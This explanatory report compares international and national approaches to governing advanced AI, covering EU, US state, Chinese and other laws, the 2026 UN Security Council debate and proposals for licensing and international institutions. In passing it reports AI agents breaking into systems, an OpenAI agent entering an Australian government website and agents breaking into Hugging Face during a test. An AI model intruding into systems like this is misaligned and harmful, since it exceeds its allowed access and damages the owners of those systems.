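# International rules and national adaptation in governing advanced AI

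## The choice between common rules and national rules

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. An agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out a task in many steps, often with access to the internet and other computers. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, and people almost everywhere use them. Almost all the binding rules come from individual states or the European Union. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether that is good enough, which rules all countries need to share, which ones each country can better write for itself, and how a shared rule can remain effective once dozens of national authorities apply it.

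### Why a national rule reaches only part of the problem

A company trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. Training largely determines what the model can do. The company then runs copies of the model in data centres, and customers use them over the internet. These steps can happen in different countries. A company could train a model in California, host it in Ireland and sell access to a customer in Singapore, who uses it to defraud pensioners in Brazil. The Brazilian police would have no authority over the training or the data centre. The American authorities would have authority over the developer, but no American would have lost anything. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone could download them and run the model on their own machines, so the hosting country could not control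 its use.

In June 2026, an agent developed by the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government website, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

Most governments are in Brazil's position, because so few countries make the models. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It attributes 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. A model counts as notable if, for example, it led on some benchmark or had more than a million monthly users. Production is concentrated partly because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Applications in healthcare, finance and education in many countries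 also rely on a small number of models, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once.

The effects of a country's rules can cross borders, as harms can. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive that kept foreign nationals from using the newest and most powerful models of Anthropic, another American developer. SecurityWeek reported that the directive overshadowed the AI discussions at that month's summit of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of wealthy democracies, where President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the decision as a significant step towards making it normal for a government to cut foreigners off from a digital service. Spillover is the usual word for the effects that a country's rule, or its lack of one, has on people in other countries.

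### What each side of the choice costs

Bengio and colleagues state the trade-off in two short paragraphs that cover most of the later argument. They write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with four problems.

One reason for common rules is that some harm falls abroad. A government deciding how strict to be will tend to count the costs and benefits at home, so the losses of Brazilian pensioners carry little weight in Washington or Dublin. Another reason is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms relocate to avoid stricter rules. A government that fears losing its AI companies may soften a rule before any of them has moved.

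Uneven capacity is a separate problem, because judging whether a model is dangerous takes specialists, computing power and information that developers mostly keep to themselves, and many governments have little of any of these. The last problem is incompatible standards, which can split markets or make safety measures less effective. If two countries both require companies to report serious AI incidents but define "incident" differently, a company has to write two reports, and neither authority can combine the other's cases with its own to look for patterns.

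Coordination would solve some of these four problems better than others. Two governments can agree on a definition of an incident and benefit immediately. Arbitrage is much harder to prevent, because an agreement does little if one attractive location stays outside it. An agreement also won't make up for a country's lack of specialists unless it provides training, money or access to others' test results.

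Against this, Bengio and colleagues set the costs of coordinating. It constrains national sovereignty: a government that has accepted a common rule cannot drop the rule on its own, even if its voters want that. It also reduces experimentation. The European Union, South Korea and California have all recently passed AI laws, each different, and the report judges it too early to assess in detail what those laws do to company practice or to actual risk. A common rule adopted now would have to pick a design before those results are in. (Waiting has a price too. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, while delay leaves people exposed.)

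Common rules can also be slow to adopt. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major national law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and negotiations among countries with different priorities can take even longer. Common rules also leave each country less room to fit rules to its own economy, culture and institutions, and countries may differ even on how much risk is acceptable.

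The same report gives the example of current rules that require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which these thresholds do not measure. A single legislature can amend an outdated threshold, but changing one set by treaty might require every party's agreement.

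The report does not quantify the advantages of common or national rules, and it makes no policy recommendations. It leaves open whether and where coordination is needed, and in what form. Where to coordinate is the most important of these questions. The balance of advantages can differ between a definition of an incident and a limit on acceptable risk, so a single answer for all of AI is unlikely to be right.

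### Setting, carrying out and checking

"Global governance" involves three decisions that people often treat as one: who sets a standard, who carries it out, and who checks that this was done properly. Each role can be international or national, regardless of who fills the other two.

A safety rule might require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone has to decide what the test consists of and what counts as a pass. Someone has to ensure the test is run, either by ordering the developer to run it or by running it in a government laboratory. Someone also has to verify that the test was honest and the result sound.

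Governments could make the standard, the checking or the testing international and keep the other two national. They could share only the standard by agreeing on one test and one pass mark, while each country's regulator imposes them and its auditor reviews the results. They could share only the checking if each country wrote and ran its own test but admitted foreign inspectors to confirm that it took place as described. Or several countries could share only the testing by paying for a joint laboratory to test every new model, with each government applying its own pass mark to the results and auditing the work itself.

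Some of these arrangements are much harder politically than others. Agreeing on a test requires a government to accept some text, while admitting foreign inspectors requires it to let outsiders near company secrets and perhaps near matters of national security. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, addressing the Security Council in November 2026, called for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of evaluating risks, and independent oversight. The baselines and methods are part of setting standards, while oversight is part of checking that they are met, and a government could accept either without the other.

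Companies have so far done much of the work of all three jobs. In 2025 twelve developers published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, usually by naming danger levels and the safeguards each level triggers. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessment of whether developers keep to these documents remained limited, and that no standardised external audits existed. They also found no established way to validate, before a model is released, its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. For many safety practices, the main question is therefore whether to have an independent checker at all, more than whether that checker should be national or international.

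### How different countries' rules can fit together

Fragmentation means differences between jurisdictions in definitions, scope, duties or enforcement. Five terms describe ways of reducing it or living with it, and the biological-weapons test can illustrate them all.

Harmonisation makes different countries' rules the same, or nearly the same. For example, every country might require the same test with the same pass mark. A floor is a minimum standard that every country must meet and any country may exceed. With a floor, every country would require at least that test and pass mark, but a cautious country could add a second test or demand a better score.

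Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test, certificate or filing in place of its own. A model that has passed in Japan needs no further test in Canada, even if the Canadian test would have been different. Interoperability requires less: countries keep different rules but arrange for evidence and procedures made for one set to be usable under another. The developer still needs a Canadian decision but can submit the Japanese results to get it. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading standards for managing risk are often interoperable already, though they use different words for the same steps.

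In preemption, a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, as when a federal law displaces state or provincial laws. A floor is also set by a higher level of government, but it rules out only weaker local requirements, whereas preemption can rule out stricter ones too. A national law that preempted all local AI rules and put little in their place would make the rules uniform but reduce protection.

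Mutual recognition can allow regulatory arbitrage. If every country must accept every other country's certificates, a developer can have its model tested by the most lenient laboratory and then sell it everywhere, without relocating. This is a reason to combine mutual recognition with a common minimum standard or some checking of the laboratories.

### Instruments, from the most binding to the least

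Governments can write any of these arrangements into several kinds of document. By formal legal force they rank roughly as follows.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join it | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since 2024 |
| Regional law | Member states and, where the law so provides, companies directly | The EU AI Act, in force since 2024 |
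| National law | People and companies within the state's reach | South Korea's framework act on AI |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on managing AI risk |
| Voluntary code | Those who sign up, by their promise alone | The safety frameworks that AI developers publish |

A rule's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect. A treaty ranks highest because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. But treaties normally impose duties on governments, and these reach companies only once a parliament or regulator has acted. Often no court can compel a state to comply. National law ranks lower but is backed by inspectors, fines and judges.

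Codes and standards can gain force from binding law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is guidance, but companies can use it to support their compliance with the binding AI Act. Codes without legal backing have a less consistent record. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies' fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments varied from one measure to the next. However, codes and standards are quicker to revise than laws because changes don't require a parliamentary vote.

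### Where governments stand

Governments disagreed over common and national rules when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems. France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Four outside speakers briefed the members: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and also chaired the Safety Report; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman wanted common standards for the most advanced AI and Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN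 meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Amodei sought common standards for testing models. Among the members, France leaned towards rules made jointly within the UN. Britain spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China favoured stronger regulation together with cross-border cooperation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted developing countries to have a proper part in shaping any standards, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. The United States opposed a global regulatory body and urged governments to build their own institutions. Russia also held that each state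 should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). On this question, the United States was therefore closer to Russia than to its allies Britain and France.

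## How AI rules differ from one jurisdiction to another

Digital Policy Alert, a public database of digital regulation, has documented more than 16,000 policy changes since 2021 in fields such as AI governance, data protection and the taxation of digital business.

In this count, a policy change is a step a government takes, such as publishing a draft, opening a consultation, or adopting or repealing a law, so a single law can account for several changes. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records one signature in July 2026, classed as a "testing requirement" at the subnational level. The researchers work from official sources, and each entry goes through a two-step review.

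The database covers more than 50 jurisdictions, so it leaves out most of the world's countries. It records what governments do, not the safety frameworks that companies adopt voluntarily. The total number of changes also doesn't measure how far the rules conflict. If two countries adopt identical laws, the count rises by at least two, but complying with both laws takes a company little more work than complying with one. Finding out how fragmented the rules are requires comparing their contents.

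### Rules for advanced models in nine jurisdictions

The European Union, South Korea and three American states decide which models need the most scrutiny partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 operations. China's main test is whether the public can use a service.

| Jurisdiction and legal force | What triggers coverage | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
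|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, binding | Any general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; above the threshold, also notification, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government: no general statute | A developer's agreement to take part | Voluntary reviews and commitments | None | None |
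| California: SB 53, binding since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, binding from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with reports to a different agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
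| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, binding in stages from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI services, binding since 2023 | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Control of illegal content; security assessment and filing if the service could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, and penalties under cybersecurity and data laws |
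| South Korea: AI framework act, binding since January 2026 | 10^26 operations for the safety duties; other triggers for sensitive uses | Risk assessment and mitigation, notices to users, labels on AI output | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act of 2025, binding but without sanctions | Developing or using AI in business | Cooperation with government policy | None; the government can investigate and advise | None |
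| UK: no statute on advanced models | Depends on the existing law that applies | Existing legal duties; model testing by agreement | Existing regulators | Depends on the existing law |

As of early December 2026, the EU, California, China and South Korea have binding rules that cover advanced models and carry sanctions. New York and Illinois will join them on 1 January 2027.

### The European Union's new dates

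The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, where a mistake can harm someone's safety or rights. The rules for models have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the training data and, except for some open-source models, document how they built the model. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour and reduce the risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. That year's amendments left this date unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

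Those amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and EU governments approved them on 29 June 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months later than planned, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to give the EU time to finish the technical standards that companies will follow. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that it doesn't change the substance of the high-risk rules.

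Companies had to meet some duties sooner. They had until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The same date applied to a new ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. When one company develops both a model and an application built on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

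### Three American states with nearly the same law

California passed the first of the three state laws on "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

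A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. The state requires the company to comply with its own framework, which makes a previously voluntary promise enforceable, but it doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. A company could therefore satisfy much of this law with a weak framework, as long as it covered every required topic and followed what it had written.

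New York's legislature passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

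Illinois copied California even more directly. Long passages of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, match California's law word for word. The most important addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028, by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The other two states have no equivalent independent check, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

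From January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and includes little about the model itself. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. That seems right for transparency about catastrophic risk, but state laws on other AI issues vary much more. Texas, for example, requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, while other states have legislated on algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance or deepfakes.

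### The American fight over preemption

The US federal government has no general statute on the safety of advanced models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six leading developers signed. The Digital Cooperation Organization's digest, *Policy Tracker*, describes the accord as voluntary and non-binding. The administration can still act forcefully in particular cases, as it did in June when it kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models.

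Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried an executive order instead. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

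In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. The framework also covered child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, calling the framework a response to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes". Technology companies made the same complaint. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned at a discussion in May that preemption would become harder the longer Congress waited, because states would keep passing different laws.

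Congress has since considered several versions. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but still let states regulate its use. In exchange, the draft included federal safety plans and audits every six months. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

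In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill on advanced models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore count as large under the federal bill but small under the state laws. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate, which goes beyond auditing whether they had followed their own plans.

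The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means.

As introduced, the bill would preempt state requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Many of the laws that differ from state to state would therefore remain, because the bill would mainly displace those that are most alike.

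Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, which changed the prospects for all this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has been rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws. The federal standard would then be a minimum rather than a replacement for state rules, so Illinois could keep an audit stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

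### China's binding measures and its voluntary framework

China has no single AI law comparable to the EU's. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issues binding measures, often jointly with other ministries. The Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to prevent illegal content, use lawful sources of training data and protect users' personal information. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content.

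China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is voluntary. The national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in 2024 as a catalogue of risks and suggested precautions. The second, in 2025, put more emphasis on the risk of humans losing control of AI. Chinese and Californian rules differ more than the framework alone suggests. The Interim Measures concentrate on content, data and public opinion, while loss of control, one of the three dangers in California's definition of catastrophic risk, appears mainly in the voluntary framework.

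South Korea's framework act combines regulation with support for industry. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists research support and stronger transparency and safety requirements among the act's measures. Japan's act puts much more emphasis on promoting AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the act sets no fine for refusing. Britain leaves AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with developers' consent.

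### One model released in three places

Suppose a San Francisco company with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. In mid-December 2026 it wants to offer a chatbot built on the model to the public in the EU, California and China.

**European Union.** The company must first notify the European Commission, well before release and within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations. Before the model goes on the EU market, it must also appoint a representative in the EU, prepare technical documentation for the AI Office to inspect on request, and adopt a copyright policy. It must publish a summary of the training data and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. If the company has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the release date.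 It doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. Because the company makes both the model and the chatbot, the AI Office supervises both.

**California.** The company should already have its safety framework online. On or before the release date, it must publish a transparency report giving basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played. The company files nothing with a state agency for the release itself, but it sends the California Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from using its models internally.

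**China.** A general chatbot for the public would almost certainly count as a service able to influence opinion. The company therefore has to complete the security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, through a provincial office, before launch. A 2024 technical document that providers use for these filings calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as political content and discrimination. The company must also file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. If it tried to serve Chinese users from abroad without complying, the authorities could have the service blocked.

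If the company used the model only inside its own offices, the Chinese measures would not apply, because the public would have no access to it. California would still require the summaries of internal risk.

By January the company would also have to deal with New York and Illinois. It could reuse much of its California paperwork in New York. It would need to file the disclosure statement to keep operating in Illinois.

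### Differences of wording and differences of substance

Some differences between these laws are mostly in wording. The EU refers to systemic risk and the American states to catastrophic risk, but the hazards overlap heavily. The EU's Code of Practice singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation have close counterparts in the state definitions. A developer can base its documents for the EU and California on many of the same tests, and California allows the transparency report to be part of a larger document.

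The underlying definitions still differ. Systemic risk under the AI Act can include serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The compute thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties but fall outside all three state laws.

Small differences in wording can also change what a law requires. California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, a condition that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

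Jurisdictions with similar compute thresholds can differ greatly in how they enforce their rules. South Korea and California both use 10^26 operations, but South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000, and a developer that neglects its safety duties is normally fined only after disobeying an order to correct the problem. For the San Francisco company, an EU fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU's AI Office can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and Chinese regulators can suspend a service, while California's law relies on civil penalties.

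Some laws allow compliance with another government's rules to count as compliance with their own, but so far these provisions cover US federal rules. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Neither state's law does the same for foreign rules. A developer can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in California or Illinois, but it can't substitute an EU filing for the state's own requirements.

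## The case for binding international rules

None of these laws binds another government. People who want binding international rules see that as the main weakness of the current arrangement. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some of the harm that advanced AI can do crosses borders.
2. One country with lax rules can undo the care that all the others take.
3. Competition punishes any company or country that is careful alone.
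4. Governments therefore need binding common limits, and need them before a disaster.

### How well the argument holds up

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio told the members of the UN Security Council that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also argued that cross-border risks require international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Few people dispute this after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. But harm that crosses borders is by itself a reason only for warnings and mutual help, as when countries on the same river warn each other of floods without adopting the same building rules.

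The strongest argument for binding international rules is that one country's lax rules can endanger people in others. Canada can't protect Canadians through its own rules alone if a model built elsewhere could help someone make a biological weapon, because an epidemic would reach Canada whatever Canadian law required. But a biased hiring tool in one country doesn't harm job applicants in another, so this argument supports common limits on catastrophic risks and little else.

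The danger from weak rules also depends on which country has them. Very few countries could host the training of a leading model today, so weak rules in Latvia would endanger almost nobody, but in the United States or China they could endanger everyone. More countries' rules will matter if training gets cheaper, or if developers publish the weights of more dangerous models.

Bengio rejected AI companies' frequent claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. He told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to. Amodei promised at the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. If developers can be careful on their own, there is less reason to force them, but Bengio answered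 that nobody should count on them to do so. The argument for binding rules holds even if competition leaves caution possible, as long as it makes caution enough of a disadvantage that one capable developer skips it.

The part of the argument most open to doubt is its conclusion that governments need binding limits now. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes the evidence dilemma, according to its web page. The risk of waiting too long is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be. A government could also accept the rest of the argument and still prefer voluntary common tests, or matching national laws in the few countries that build the models.

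### What supporters asked for in 2026

Bengio made the most demanding proposal at the Security Council, which was to require a licence for frontier AI, as for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. The check before training matters because a model can do damage before its release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during an internal test, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bengio also wanted developers to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to examine developers' work closely.

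Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, went further in *Statement* (2026). He called on every country to require licences before development and before release, and to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted a halt to work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. He addressed these demands to each government separately, so they don't depend on a treaty.

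Amodei preferred to start with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would therefore add most if it required governments to make developers test for this danger and block dangerous requests. Amodei also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify what models can do, and mandatory reporting of incidents that matter for global security, according to Infobae's *Anthropic alerta en ONU de riesgos de IA* (2026).

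Altman's requests were mostly about information. According to Xinhua, he wanted common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. That is close to Bengio's standard, but Xinhua does not mention any authority that would judge the evidence, as licensing requires.

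Two days before the Council met, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal organised by Finland and Norway. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Guterres welcomed it. In his farewell address to world leaders, he also called for "responsible pacing" of AI, Aguirre reported, whereas the appeal's organisers had chosen not to ask for a slowdown.

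France was not among the first signatories. At the Council, Barrot urged states to strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Shang and Tan. In October, he wrote on X that common rules need mechanisms to ensure compliance. The document France produced in November was much softer. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. Developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways of interrupting them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). But the safety standards that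 signatories promise to meet are set or recognised by national authorities, and the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

The Indian Express reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better emergency response and said countries should give equal weight to development and security. Neither his remarks nor China's support for stronger regulation and cooperation would by itself limit what a Chinese company may train.

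These proposals differ most in whether a public authority could stop a model. Bengio's and Aguirre's licences would allow that. Altman's requests and the Paris declaration would mainly give governments better information, and Amodei's requests would add a ban on one especially dangerous use.

### Four possible institutions

The range of possible institutions was already fairly clear in 2023. That year, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, described a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The designs under discussion in 2026 overlap with that list.

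| Design | What states would give up | How compliance checks would work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Very little: some money, and some control over the official account of the risks | A panel imposes no duties, so there is nothing to check |
| Standard setter with inspections | The right to choose their own tests and limits; some secrecy about data centres and unreleased models | Governments and developers declare what they have; inspectors visit and repeat tests |
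| Licensing body | The final say over whether a company on their territory may train or release a model | Experts review evidence before training and before release; the body monitors licensees and can withdraw a licence |
| China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation | Some freedom to restrict exports of hardware and exchanges of researchers | Its announced aims concern access and cooperation, and include no limits on models to check |

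Inspection would be difficult even if governments were willing. Suppose a common rule requires every model above a certain size to pass a biological-weapons test before release. Inspectors would first need to find out which models exist, and could start from a register of large data centres and the chips in them. They would then have to run the test on each model or watch someone else run it. Finally, they would need to confirm that customers are using the model that passed, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Companies and security agencies would have reasons to resist at every stage.

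A treaty could set the conditions for an AI licence and leave each country's regulator to issue it, so licensing would not require a single world office. National or regional authorities already license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, the three fields Bengio used as comparisons. States would give up less authority than they would to a world office, but, as with mutual recognition, someone would have to check that no regulator was too lenient.

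China announced its plan for a global AI body in July 2025. An opinion article by TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, summarised its aims as equal access to AI, closer collaboration across borders, and fewer restrictions on hardware and exchanges of talent. The plan most closely resembles the access partnership that Ho and colleagues described. The United States would have the most to give up, because it restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The body could help countries with few specialists of their own, but it would not provide the common limits that advocates of binding rules want unless its members added them later.

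### What the UN has built

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can bind a government or a company.

The Panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the direction of AI research to jobs, security, human rights and child safety. It warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. By September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it was warning that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre.

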